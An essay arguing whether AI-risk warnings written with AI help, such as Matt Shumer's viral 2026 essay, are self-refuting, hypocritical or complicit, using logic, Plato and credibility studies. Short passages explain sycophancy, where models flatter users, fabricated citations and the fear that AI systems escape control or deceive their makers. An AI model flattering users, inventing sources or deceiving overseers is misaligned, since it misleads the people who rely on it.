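# Using AI to reason about AI risk: self-defeating or legitimate?

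## What the objection says and what AI-assisted warnings look like

An AI-assisted warning is a public claim that artificial intelligence (AI) poses a serious danger, made by someone who used an AI system to help research, argue or write it. Critics call such warnings self-defeating because they think nobody should use a technology to argue that it is dangerous. Defenders see ordinary tool use, like typing a complaint about computers on a computer. There are several versions of the objection and several ways of using AI, but both sides tend to argue as though there were only one of each.

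One such warning drew tens of millions of views on X in February 2026. Matt Shumer, chief executive of a company that sells an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite, posted the nearly 5,000-word essay, "Something Big Is Happening", on February 10. He later said he wrote it for his parents, after a weekend at home trying to explain to them what the newest AI systems could do.

The essay opens in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most were not paying attention. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the shortened version that Fortune ran a day later, puts AI at the same stage. Shumer's main evidence is his own job. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product, which the AI has already tested by clicking through its buttons. He writes that lawyers, accountants, doctors and writers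 are next, and passes on an estimate of one to five years from the people who build the systems. He also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time. Shumer himself goes further and concludes that no work done on a computer is safe in the medium term. He advises readers to pay for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day and build up savings. The longer original also covers more than jobs. In passages that robertyjlai (2026) translated into Chinese in *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer writes that each generation of AI helps to build a smarter successor, a process that researchers call an intelligence explosion, and that the people closest to the work believe it has begun.

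Business Insider's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* reported over 60 million views by the following evening, and robertyjlai gave 87 million as of late June. These figures are only a rough guide to the essay's reach, because X's counts are not always reliable and not everyone who views a post reads it.

Shumer was open about the AI's part when interviewers asked. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), a repost of his interview with New York Magazine, has the fullest account in his own words. He gave the AI articles he had read over the years, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and asked it to interview him. The first round of questions took him more than an hour. After a second round he had what he called a "huge dossier" of everything he believed and wanted to explain, and he used the AI to work on his ideas and their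 phrasing. According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), an unsigned summary of another interview, the system was Anthropic's Claude, and Shumer wrote the first draft himself after those hours of preparation, then returned to Claude for criticism and wording. In Fortune's version he thanks three people for reviewing early drafts and does not mention AI help with the writing. He told New York Magazine that he had since posted about the AI's help because he thought people should know, and he has argued that this help proves his point.

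Many readers liked the essay. Mediafax's *Scrisoarea virală a unui CEO care compară inteligența artificială cu COVID-19* reported that Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian agreed with it wholeheartedly, and the blogger at ma.tt (2026) called it the post he had wanted to write and send to friends.

Much of the criticism of Shumer's essay may well be right, but it had nothing to do with his use of AI to write it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype". He pointed out that Shumer had offered no data for his claim that AI now writes whole apps without error. Shumer had also cited a well-known measure of how long a task AI can complete, but had not mentioned that the measure requires only a 50% success rate. Others pointed to his commercial interests. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes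 a Daily Wire journalist who mocked a seller of AI tools for telling people that their only way out is to buy AI tools.

A third group did object to the use of AI. In Mediaite's round-up, Jeffrey Bilbro, the editor of the magazine Front Porch Republic, dismissed the essay as "AI-generated word salad". Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, wrote that a language model had very clearly co-authored it. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, had no doubt that Shumer used AI, and also called the result sloppy. As Shumer paraphrased it in the New York Magazine interview, the complaint is that people should ignore the essay because it is AI-written. That argument is missing a premise, and several quite different ones would complete it. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what kind of system Shumer was using, what people mean by the danger, and two ways in which such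 systems commonly go wrong.

### The tool and the danger

A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a request. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The randomness is one reason the same question can get two different answers. To train the model, developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. They then train it further, using people's ratings of its replies and tasks that a program can score, so that it answers a request instead of merely continuing it. Current systems such as Claude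 and ChatGPT can also search the web, run code and work for long stretches unattended. The basic procedure does not include looking up a statement before producing it. The output is accurate to the extent that training made accurate text likely, or that a search supplied the facts and the model used them properly.

"AI risk" loosely covers at least three kinds of harm. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. The second is misuse, in which people use working systems for harm, such as building weapons or seizing power. The third is damage to jobs and institutions, which rapid adoption could cause even if the systems stay under control and nobody misuses them. Amodei's list of concerns, as Gizmodo reported it, includes "autonomy risks" and misuse for destruction and for seizing power. People differ enormously in how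 bad they expect things to get. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post that the writer Cal Newport quotes. He was backing Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the company and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives in a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, Fortune (2026) reported. Shumer's essay touches on loss of control but is overwhelmingly about jobs. The difference matters here because someone who fears for paralegals' jobs and someone who fears that AI systems will deceive their makers have different reasons to be wary of a model's help.

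Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. Training on human ratings is part of the cause, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. Suppose one writer asks a sycophantic model whether the reasoning holds up in an essay arguing that AI will end civilisation, and another asks the same about an essay calling that worry a fantasy. The model praises both essays, and both writers become more confident without learning anything about AI.

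A fabricated citation is a reference that a model has made up. References have a regular form (surnames, a year, a title, a journal), so a model can produce a plausible one even if no such work exists. Anyone who looks for the work will catch this quickly. It is worse when a model cites a real article that does not support the claim, because a reader has to read the article to find the error. Web search makes fabricated citations rarer but does less to prevent misdescriptions of real articles. A fake source does more damage than usual in a warning, because an opponent who finds one has an excuse to ignore the rest.

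Errors of both kinds get harder to notice as models improve. Marcus quotes a friend, a skilled programmer who shared much of Shumer's experience with the new coding systems. The friend thought this made the systems more dangerous, because the closer a system comes to looking right, the more readily people trust it when they shouldn't. The friend was talking about code, but errors in a written argument are arguably harder to catch, since readers can't run it to see whether it crashes.

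### Six levels of assistance

"Written with AI" can describe anything from an article in which a model corrected a comma to one that its supposed author has barely read. The scale below orders these uses by how much the model contributes, from least to most. The example throughout is an invented hospital doctor who wants to warn that hospitals are handing triage (sorting patients by urgency) to AI systems faster than anyone can check them.

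1. Finding sources. The doctor asks the model for studies and incident reports on automated triage, then opens and reads them herself.
2. Polishing language. She has finished her article, and the model corrects the grammar and cuts the long sentences. Every claim was there before.
3. Criticising a human draft. She asks for the weakest step in her argument. The model replies that she has compared the software with an ideal nurse, when the real alternative is a tired one at four in the morning. She decides whether that is fair and rewrites the passage herself.
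4. Drafting from a human's points. She dictates eight points and the model turns them into an article. The points are hers, while the order, the emphasis and most of the sentences are the model's.
5. Supplying the arguments. She already believes that hospitals should stop, and asks the model for the best reasons. Some of them had never occurred to her.
6. Supplying the conclusion. She has no settled view. She asks the model whether automated triage is dangerous, gets a yes with reasons attached, and publishes it under her name.

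The levels are ordered roughly by how much of the thinking has moved from the person to the model. Finding sources is the lowest level, yet a search that happens to miss every study favourable to the software could shape the doctor's view more than any amount of polishing. Most real work also mixes levels. *Model Behavior* (Azhar and Swedback, 2026) describes how Azhar, a technology writer, has a team of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) but still starts nearly every piece by hand.

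The scale also leaves out whether anyone checked the result. *Your Coworkers Are Becoming "Meat Proxies" for AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a developer calls people who forward AI-generated text or code without review "meat proxies". A doctor who takes her conclusion from a model and forwards it unread fits that description. She would not fit it if she spent a month testing the conclusion against patient records before publishing, though it would still have come from the model. Even someone who asks only for a light polish can fail to notice that the model has changed "may" to "will".

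According to TBPN Digest, Shumer wrote the first draft of his essay himself, which would limit Claude's work on the text to criticism and polishing. New York Magazine describes a dossier of his beliefs and questions to the AI about how to express each one, which sounds closer to drafting from a human's points. The two accounts can be reconciled, but they leave it unclear how many of the sentences began with him. In both, Shumer told Claude his positions, so Claude did not supply the conclusion. It is harder to say whether Claude supplied any of the arguments, because he had given it other people's articles, and dozens of questions from any interviewer, human or AI, will influence what a person ends up saying. Both accounts also rely on Shumer's own word. Readers who recognised the style of a language model may have been right, but they cannot tell from the style whether the model reworded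 his reasons or came up with them.

### Five objections under one name

The missing premise in "AI-written, so ignore it" could be any of the following.

1. The warning contradicts itself: using AI to argue that AI is dangerous shows the claim to be false, or shows that the speaker does not believe it.
2. The warner is a hypocrite, who uses and perhaps pays for the very thing that he or she tells others to fear or restrain.
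3. The source is unreliable on this subject, because a model that may be mistaken, biased or deceptive cannot be trusted to help assess the danger of models.
4. The words are not the speaker's own, so no person stands behind them in the way that readers of a warning expect.
5. The writer's judgement is weakened, because leaning on a model dulls the ability to tell whether the warning is true.

Each of these objections needs its own answer because each depends on different facts. Whether a warning contradicts itself depends on exactly what it claims, and whether the warner is a hypocrite depends on what they ask of other people. Reliability has to be measured for each model and topic. Deciding whose words they are requires knowing how the text was produced and what its readers took it to be, and the worry about judgement calls for studies of people who write with AI over time. The level of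 assistance matters more to some objections than to others. A critic who thinks any use of AI is hypocritical must condemn a doctor who lets a model correct her commas as well as one who lets it choose her conclusion, but a critic who says the words are not her own has little reason to object to the corrected commas. Proof that Claude invents sources would not show whether Shumer is a hypocrite, and a defender who cleared him of hypocrisy would still have to find out whether any invented sources got into the essay.

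## Does a warning about AI contradict itself if AI helped write it?

Very few warnings about AI contradict themselves. Some critics, however, mean "self-defeating" literally. They think a person who uses AI to write such a warning has contradicted himself, so readers can dismiss the warning without looking at the evidence for it.

### What self-refutation is

A claim is self-refuting if its content, or the act of stating it, shows it to be false. The content of "There are no truths" makes it false in any medium, because if it were true, there would be at least one truth. "I am not speaking" is false when said aloud because of the act of saying it, but a silent person can truthfully write it on a card. Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel coined the term "performative contradiction" for an utterance that conflicts with what the speaker must presuppose to make it.

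The philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out the logic in "Self-Refutation: A Formal Analysis" (1964), which Brandon (1982) reviews in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*. Mackie looked at phrases that turn one statement into another, such as "John believes that" or "I am shouting that". Write d for the phrase and dp for the statement it makes out of p. Trouble starts when someone attaches d to the claim that there is nothing to which d applies:

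d(there is no p such that dp) → there is a p such that dp

If a woman shouts that she is shouting nothing, her claim is false because she is shouting it. Mackie called this pragmatic self-refutation, and his law holds whatever phrase replaces "shouting". She may still have been quiet until then, and she could have truthfully whispered that she was shouting nothing.

Absolute self-refutation needs a closer link between a phrase and the truth of the statement it introduces. "It is true that" has this link because every statement p entails that p is true. The claim that nothing is true therefore entails that something is true, so it is false no matter who makes it or how. Mackie also found claims that may be true even though nobody can coherently assert them. Descartes could never have coherently asserted that he was not thinking, but Brandon points out that the claim is true now that Descartes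 is dead.

Now let d stand for "a language model writes that". A statement can be true without any model having written it, so this phrase does not produce absolute self-refutation. Asserting something also doesn't commit a person to the view that a model wrote it. Only the pragmatic law still applies, and the claim it refutes is that language models write nothing, which hardly anyone who warns about AI is claiming.

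### Does using a thing imply that it is safe?

The objection looks more plausible as an argument in steps:

1. The warner claims that AI is dangerous.
2. Anyone who uses a thing implies that it is safe to use.
3. The warner used AI.
4. So the warner both asserts and denies that AI is dangerous.

The weak step in the charge of contradiction is the inference that anyone who uses AI must think it safe. People often use things they know to be dangerous. A chemist who publishes on a solvent's toxicity may have handled it daily for years under an extractor hood. Her use of it shows at most that she thought it worth the risk for this purpose and with these precautions.

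The argument also uses "AI" to mean different things. The hospital doctor in the earlier example warns about triage software that nobody checks, and she uses a language model to correct her grammar. Even if her use implied that the language model was harmless, it would imply nothing about the triage software. The same applies to someone who fears what more capable systems will do in ten years, or to someone who thinks a tool does little harm to any one user but a lot when everybody relies on it.

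Still, the step does hold for warnings that condemn the same use of AI the warner has just made. Suppose a man writes that language models corrupt every text they touch, and he does so in a text that a model drafted. By offering the text to readers he treats it as sound, while claiming that it can't be. The two conflict, but the conflict doesn't show which is false. Perhaps models do corrupt every text and he was careless to use one. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006), a conference paper, quotes the philosopher Harvey Siegel's account of self-refutation, on which defending a doctrine requires a person to give it up. The careless writer can keep his doctrine if he gives up the draft.

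A warning about AI can be true even if the person giving it doesn't believe it. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining" is absurd to assert but may be true, because the weather doesn't depend on the speaker's beliefs. Similarly, the danger of AI doesn't depend on what the writer of a warning believes. A critic might say that using AI to write the warning shows that the writer doesn't believe it, but that is a charge of hypocrisy against the writer.

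### Five warnings

AI's help in writing a warning about AI can refute the warning, be in tension with it, support it or be irrelevant to it, depending on what the writer claims.

A text arguing that AI cannot produce a coherent argument is a counterexample to its own conclusion if the argument is coherent and an AI constructed it, rather than only correcting the punctuation. Copying the text out by hand would not change this, because the claim is about what AI can ever do. A single coherent text would not refute the weaker claim that AI usually cannot produce a coherent argument.

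Suppose someone uses AI to help write the warning "No one should use AI for anything." Using AI would disprove a claim that no one uses it, but it doesn't disprove a rule against using it, just as smoking doesn't disprove the advice not to smoke. The help still conflicts with the warning, even if AI only corrected the commas, because the rule has no exceptions and the writer broke it while announcing it. He probably doesn't mean "anything" literally, in which case he should say which uses he would allow.

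The warning that writing with AI erodes thought is also awkward to make with AI's help, and more so the more the model contributed. If the warning is true and its author has relied on models for years, readers have a reason to trust his reasoning less. Critics can't use that reason to dismiss the warning, because it assumes the warning is true. A well-argued essay doesn't refute the warning either, since the erosion is supposed to be gradual and one writer who still thinks clearly doesn't disprove a general tendency.

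If AI helps write a warning that future systems may escape human control, that has no bearing on whether the warning is true, because the warning is about systems that don't exist yet. A present-day model tightening a few paragraphs on request is very weak evidence that people can direct present-day models, at least on that kind of task. People who fear loss of control mostly accept this already. They may have other reasons to distrust a model's help on this subject, but those concern its reliability, not any contradiction.

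If AI's help has any bearing on the claim that AI will replace writers, it supports the claim. A good text that a model helped to write is evidence that models can do part of a writer's job. Shumer listed writing among the exposed fields, and he told readers who had never found time to write a book that they could get it done with AI. He followed his own advice when he used Claude for his essay, so the charge of contradiction against him fails. But he went further and claimed that the AI's help counted in his favour.

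### Shumer's reply

In an interview that QOSHE reposted, New York Magazine asked Shumer whether he had used AI. He replied, "that's kind of the point", and said that if an essay written with AI's help got millions of views, "it's clearly good enough". In a passage that Mediaite quotes, Megan McArdle of The Washington Post argued more boldly that if "AI-generated word salad" can convince a lot of people that AI will be the biggest disruption since fire, they should raise their estimate of how disruptive it will be.

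Bayes' rule gives a way to check how far an estimate should move:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The essay's success gives a little support to the first claim, that Claude writes well, because the essay was more likely to succeed if Claude writes well than if it doesn't. But Shumer had put in hours of preparation and three people had reviewed his drafts, so the essay might have done well even with a mediocre model. Views also measure how far a text spreads, which depends on the subject and timing as well as the prose. And if the essay's merits are evidence of what AI can do, so are its faults, including the missing data that Marcus complained about, at least where the faults were Claude's and not Shumer's.

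Shumer's essay should barely change the odds that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If Claude writes well, the essay would have done about equally well on X in February 2026 whether firms later stop hiring juniors or keep hiring them and get more work done, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The essay bears on job losses only indirectly, by giving some evidence of an ability that those losses would require.

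Shumer allowed for this gap. He wrote that AI could be capable of massive disruption by the end of 2026, but that the effects would take time to ripple through the economy. He expected slower change in heavily regulated industries and where someone has to sign off on the work and take legal responsibility. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed with him that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his other conclusions irresponsible.

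Some of the companies that use AI most are still hiring. Every, a media company run by Dan Shipper, grew from about 15 people to around 30 in a year while automating everything it could, according to the newsletter Platformer. Shipper said that almost every writer now uses AI and that most of them keep quiet about it. He explained the hiring by saying that AI is "trained on the residue of human expertise" and can't go beyond it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that Anthropic still hires developers because someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers and decide what to build next (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two firms benefiting from an AI boom are a poor sample of the labour market, and both men have an interest in giving an optimistic answer. Shipper's explanation might also stop being true as models improve. But the two firms do show that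 a job can survive when AI takes over many of its tasks.

The essay supports McArdle's version of the argument somewhat better, because mass persuasion would itself be a kind of disruption. If a model can sway millions of people with bad prose, that is a problem whether or not it replaces paralegals. But her argument works only if the AI did the persuading, and bad prose by humans often goes viral too. The essay is even weaker evidence about loss of control, because by Shumer's account, Claude helped with the text he wanted in the way he asked.

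### Plato's complaint about writing

Plato used writing to criticise writing. In the *Phaedrus* (274c–277a), Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers his invention of letters to King Thamus as an elixir of memory and wisdom. In the translation on Perseus, an online library, Thamus answers that people who trust writing will stop using their memories, and that it will give them "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom". Socrates adds that written words are like figures in a painting, and that anyone who questions them gets the same answer every time. He also says that they reach people who don't understand them as well as people who do, and that they need their author to defend them against unfair attacks. At best, he says, they remind readers of what they already know.

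A little after the story, Socrates says that no written work deserves serious attention. He can say this aloud without contradicting himself, but Plato put it in writing, so a reader whom the passage convinces has learned from a piece of writing that writing should not convince her. Mary Margaret Mackenzie's *Paradox in Plato's 'Phaedrus'* considers this contradiction in its strongest form and connects it with Mackie's pragmatic self-refutation.

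Scholars have explained Plato's apparent contradiction in several ways. The editor's introduction to one translation of the *Phaedrus* reads Plato as criticizing people who treat their own writing as a container of knowledge, when only a mind can hold knowledge. Plato can then write reminders without contradicting himself. Staehler, in *Theuth Versus Thamus*, describes two schools that look for something special about the dialogues. The Straussians, American interpreters inspired by Leo Strauss, exempt the dialogues because they have the flexibility of speech, while the Tübingen School in Germany connects them with a teaching that Plato left unwritten. Mackenzie thinks Plato meant the contradiction to provoke. A reader who argues with the passage is doing philosophy because of a book, which the passage seems to rule out. Sutherland (2022), in *Plato's Prescription*, also treats the contradiction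 as a device for drawing the reader in, not as a shortcoming.

The narrower reading of the complaint is the most useful one for AI. A writer who warns people not to mistake a model's fluent answers for knowledge can consistently let a model find her sources, as long as she then reads them. Claiming an exemption is riskier, because every user would like to think that his own use is the careful one. Shumer could at least point out that he had Claude question him before it worked on his prose. The Tübingen reply has a rough counterpart too, in a warning that rests on trial data or incident records outside the text, which readers can look up. None of this rescues a writer who really means that no AI-assisted text deserves attention and says so in one. (Socrates' complaint about silence also fits a printed essay better than a chatbot, which will answer questions all day, though not necessarily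 with the author's reasons.)

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories. Socrates rebukes him, saying that people at the shrine of Dodona were once content to listen to an oak or a rock, provided it spoke the truth, but Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking and where he comes from. That is a good answer to anyone who would ignore an essay merely because an AI wrote it, at least if the reader can check its claims.

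### An editorial against AI, by AI

In September 2023, the editorial board of the St. Louis Post-Dispatch told Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, to write an editorial arguing that AI "should not be used in journalism". The board edited the result lightly for style and printed it with an explanatory note as *AI wrote this editorial* (2023). The editorial grants that AI may have some benefits but argues against using it in journalism. One of its main reasons, in a passage that the DP Tribune quotes, is that AI can undermine the credibility of news. The board found the arguments lucid and persuasive, and in its note called the experiment an "ironic and disturbing success".

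A commentator in Hot Air's *AI writes op-ed opposing AI* (2023) asked whether Bing Chat could be arguing itself out of a job. The joke treats the program as though it had reached the conclusion itself, but the board had put the conclusion in its command, and Bing Chat supplied the arguments. If the board had left the word "not" out of the command, Bing Chat would very likely have produced an equally fluent editorial in favour of AI. Holding a conclusion takes more than arguing for it. Someone who holds one relies on it when deciding what to do, defends it against objections and drops it if the reasons for it turn out to be bad. A student who is assigned a side by lot in a debating contest may argue brilliantly for it while believing the opposite.

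Seven months earlier, Microsoft's chatbot had appeared to defend itself when the Associated Press asked about its behaviour, replying that it was "unfair and inaccurate to portray me as an insulting chatbot" (quoted in Willison, 2023). It is simpler to suppose that the program produced text to suit each request than that it resented criticism in February and wanted to be kept out of newsrooms by September. Models may still have stable leanings on some subjects, but an essay written on request is poor evidence of them.

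Bing Chat's editorial therefore doesn't show that Bing Chat held a view that using it could contradict. The newspaper is more open to the charge of contradiction, because it published an AI-written case against using AI in journalism. If the board had signed the editorial as its own opinion, it would have broken the rule it was announcing. Instead, it presented the text as an experiment and said it hoped to start a discussion, which it could do without endorsing the text's argument. Shumer, by contrast, published his essay under his own name and told interviewers that he believed it.

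The best evidence for the editorial's conclusion came from an article published the same month, *If AI 'writers' were human, they would have been fired*, by Paul Farhi of The Washington Post (2023). It described AI-generated news stories that got simple interest calculations wrong and muddled the order of the Star Wars films. It also described an obituary, apparently another outlet's story put through rewriting software, with a headline that called a former basketball player "useless at 42". Those errors count against using AI in newsrooms regardless of who wrote the editorial. The editorial itself slightly supports the worry about trust, since a program filled a newspaper column with a persuasive opinion that nobody involved had to believe.

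## Hypocrisy and paying for the technology one warns about

Someone who warns about AI while using it is a hypocrite only if he asks other people to give up what he allows himself. Most warnings about AI come with a different demand, such as a law or a halt to building stronger systems. Even a hypocrite may be right about the danger, though people may have good reason to trust him less. Paying for AI is a separate problem, because even a consistent critic's money goes to the companies whose work he fears.

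### "You use it yourself"

Shahzeen Attari studies how people think about energy use. After she gave a seminar, someone asked why anyone should listen to her, since she had flown there. Logicians call it tu quoque, Latin for "you too", when someone concludes that a speaker is wrong because she does what she tells others not to do. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a flight warms the planet by the same amount whoever is on it. In *No One's Perfect*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Attari compares the question to doubting a smoker who tells someone to stop smoking. She would listen to the smoker if the argument held up, because she doesn't know what keeps him smoking.

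A speaker's conduct matters when listeners have to take his word for something. If an engineer says that a bridge is about to collapse and then drives his children across it, people who rely on his expertise can reasonably doubt that he believes it. But his conduct is a reason for doubt only if the belief would have made him act differently. Someone who thought that a chatbot leaked everything typed into it wouldn't paste in his medical records, but the belief that future systems may escape human control gives no such reason to avoid asking a current one to shorten an opening paragraph.

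Philosophers also ask whether a hypocrite has the standing, or right, to blame people who deserve it. G. A. Cohen's "Casting the First Stone" (2006) described two ways of silencing a critic without disputing what she says: pointing out that she does the same thing, or that she helped bring about what she condemns. R. Jay Wallace (2010) argued that anyone who blames others commits himself to examining his own conduct, and that a hypocrite who fails to do so treats his own interests as more important than theirs. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller (2018) held that a hypocrite loses the right to blame because he is disposed to blame others but not himself for the same fault. A man who says that using ChatGPT is wrong, and that he is wrong to keep using it, would therefore keep his standing. Macalester Bell (2013) rejected the idea that standing can be lost. She thought hypocrisy was a fault in the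 critic, but that the criticism could still be correct and useful.

Whoever is right, many warnings don't blame anyone. The doctor in the earlier example can warn about unchecked triage software without accusing her colleagues. If she calls them reckless for letting a language model write their letters to patients when it also writes hers, they can fairly tell her to look at her own conduct first, but the hospital would still have to check the triage software.

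### What the warning asks for

A call for everyone to stop using AI also applies to the person who makes it, and he can't excuse his own use for reasons he wouldn't accept from his readers.

A call for regulation is different. A woman who wants a lower speed limit can drive at the present one without hypocrisy, because she is asking for a rule that would bind her along with everyone else. Someone who uses ChatGPT can likewise want the law to require safety tests before a company releases a new model. Someone who wants developers to pause building stronger systems isn't exempting herself, since she doesn't build any. A developer that calls for a pause while training its next model is much more open to the charge of hypocrisy, though it could reply that it would stop if its rivals did. Shumer asked nobody to give up AI, so the charge doesn't apply to him.

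Attari would probably find this too simple. Resources for the Future's *New Episode of Resources Radio on the Credibility of Climate Communicators* quotes a podcast interview in which she disagrees with climate advocates who say that only policy matters, not individual behaviour, and her experiments give her some reason to disagree.

### The climate researcher with the large house

Attari and two colleagues measured how a researcher's own habits affect his credibility with an audience. In their 2016 experiments, people read about a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised his listeners to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport. Each participant read one of 18 versions, which gave different details about him. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, he averaged +0.55 when a question from the audience revealed that he used little energy at home, and 0.00 when it revealed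 that he used a lot.

*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) extended the experiment to policy. It recruited 3,646 Americans online and gave each person one of 12 versions of the talk. The researcher offered the same personal advice and then recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. In half the versions, he told a questioner that he had a modest home, a low energy bill and green electricity. In the other half, he said he had a large home and a high bill, and had not bothered with green electricity or efficient appliances. His credibility averaged +0.51 with the modest home and +0.07 with the large one. Support for his policy fell less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, except for renewable energy, where the difference was only 0.07 and could have been due to chance.

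In a separate study with 1,772 participants, Attari and colleagues described a researcher who used to fly a lot or waste energy at home but had since cut back. Participants found him about as credible as a researcher with a low carbon footprint, even if he had only partly reformed.

These results apply best to someone who tells readers to quit ChatGPT but keeps his own subscription. Every researcher in the experiments had told his audience to save energy, so the one with the large home was ignoring his own advice. Someone who asks only for AI regulation would probably lose less credibility, but the experiments didn't include the closest match, a researcher who asked only for a carbon tax.

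The credibility scale also partly builds in the result, because two of its six statements were that the researcher had good reasons for his behaviour and that it was consistent with his advice. Each statement could move the score by up to 0.33, so in principle those two could account for the entire gap of 0.44. They can't explain the fall in support for his policies, because participants answered the policy question first.

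Attari and colleagues found that participants were more sensitive to a researcher's energy use at home than to flying, although flying makes up much more of a typical researcher's carbon footprint. They thought that many people might excuse flying as part of the job. A researcher who uses language models to study their dangers has a similar excuse, but a campaigner against chatbots who uses one to plan his holidays does not.

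A person can also look like a hypocrite without losing influence. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, showed 491 Americans profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and one who gave public lectures. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In a second study, with 636 people, a scientist who took part in civil disobedience also reduced trust in his or her whole field. Thürmer and colleagues were testing activism and not personal energy use, so people may call a campaigner a hypocrite fairly freely. (Readers may also mark down a text just because AI helped to write it, which is a different reaction.)

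### Paying the developers

Suppose a woman pays OpenAI $20 a month, asks only for regulation and blames nobody. She is consistent, but she may still be guilty of complicity, Cohen's other charge. Developers need money, data and public acceptance to build more capable systems, and she supplies a little of each. If she could manage without a chatbot and believes that those systems could lead to catastrophe, it is hard to see why she should keep helping to build them.

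Cancelling a subscription only stops the payments. A Guardian opinion piece, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), tells free users to delete the app too, because their conversations "still feed the machine". That is a campaigner's claim, and whether a company trains on a conversation depends on its policy and the user's settings. But free users also add to the usage figures that companies show investors. Bowman, in *Against Vibes Part 2*, finds this argument "pretty compelling". He also thinks that people who use AI uncritically lend credibility to the industry's claims about it.

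That last effect could be much larger for a public warner than for an ordinary customer. If one in ten thousand of the first 60 million views of Shumer's essay led to a $20-a-month subscription, the essay brought developers about $1.4 million a year, or 6,000 times what one subscriber pays. The rate is hypothetical, but at any plausible rate his recommendation brought in far more than his own subscription. A writer who says that AI helped with her warning also recommends it, though less directly, because readers learn that even a worried person finds it worth using.

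Bowman, a university academic, dislikes the industry but doubts that subscriptions give it any power. He argues that investors and lenders keep the industry going, that most subscriptions seem to lose money, and that the companies might even be better off if people boycotted them. This goes too far, because investors put money in expecting customers to pay later. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an anonymous source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Investors would notice if every customer left, but it is far less clear that they would notice the loss of one.

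### The boycotts

People who worry about AI risk have been debating a boycott since OpenAI introduced its $20 subscription. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum listed arguments for and against without taking a side. A boycott would avoid paying a company that might cause the catastrophe, and it might make warnings more convincing. Animal activists, for comparison, are usually vegetarian or vegan. But one subscription makes little or no difference, and talk of boycotts could distract from lobbying. People can also use AI to understand the technology, or to earn more money to donate to safety research.

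Another contributor, who sympathised with the campaign group PauseAI, wondered about using only older models to avoid creating demand for new ones. That wouldn't achieve much with a subscription, because it pays the company whichever model the customer picks. Running a freely downloadable model on one's own computer would avoid paying the company. Bowman has no qualms about doing this, though he calls the models he has tried little more than toys.

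QuitGPT, which began in late January 2026, is a much bigger campaign with a narrower purpose. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes its founders as left-leaning teenagers and twentysomethings. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon about a month later. Its organisers want OpenAI's executives to stop such donations and the company to refuse work on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower charity Psst.org, they said, "we are not an anti-AI movement." Euronews (2026) reported that the campaign recommends other chatbots, including Claude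 and Google's Gemini.

A supporter of QuitGPT, the boycott of OpenAI, can consistently write leaflets with Claude. But if he mainly fears losing control of AI, switching to Claude just moves his $20 to another company that builds increasingly capable systems. In February, a contributor on the forum asked whether effective altruists should back the boycott anyway, since even a 5% chance of hurting or reforming OpenAI might justify the effort. The contributor disclosed that their own health organisation used an OpenAI model, on free credits, in a tool for clinical decisions.

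It is hard to tell how many people have cancelled. Organisers counted 17,000 pledges on their website early on, which TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called difficult to verify. By late February they claimed 1.2 million participants. The 2.5 million they claimed in early March included people who had only pledged to stop or shared the news on social media, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) found a count of four million on the campaign's website in June. In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers put the total at 4.5 million but estimated that they had directly caused only a little over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org hadn't verified either number.

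### How much money is involved

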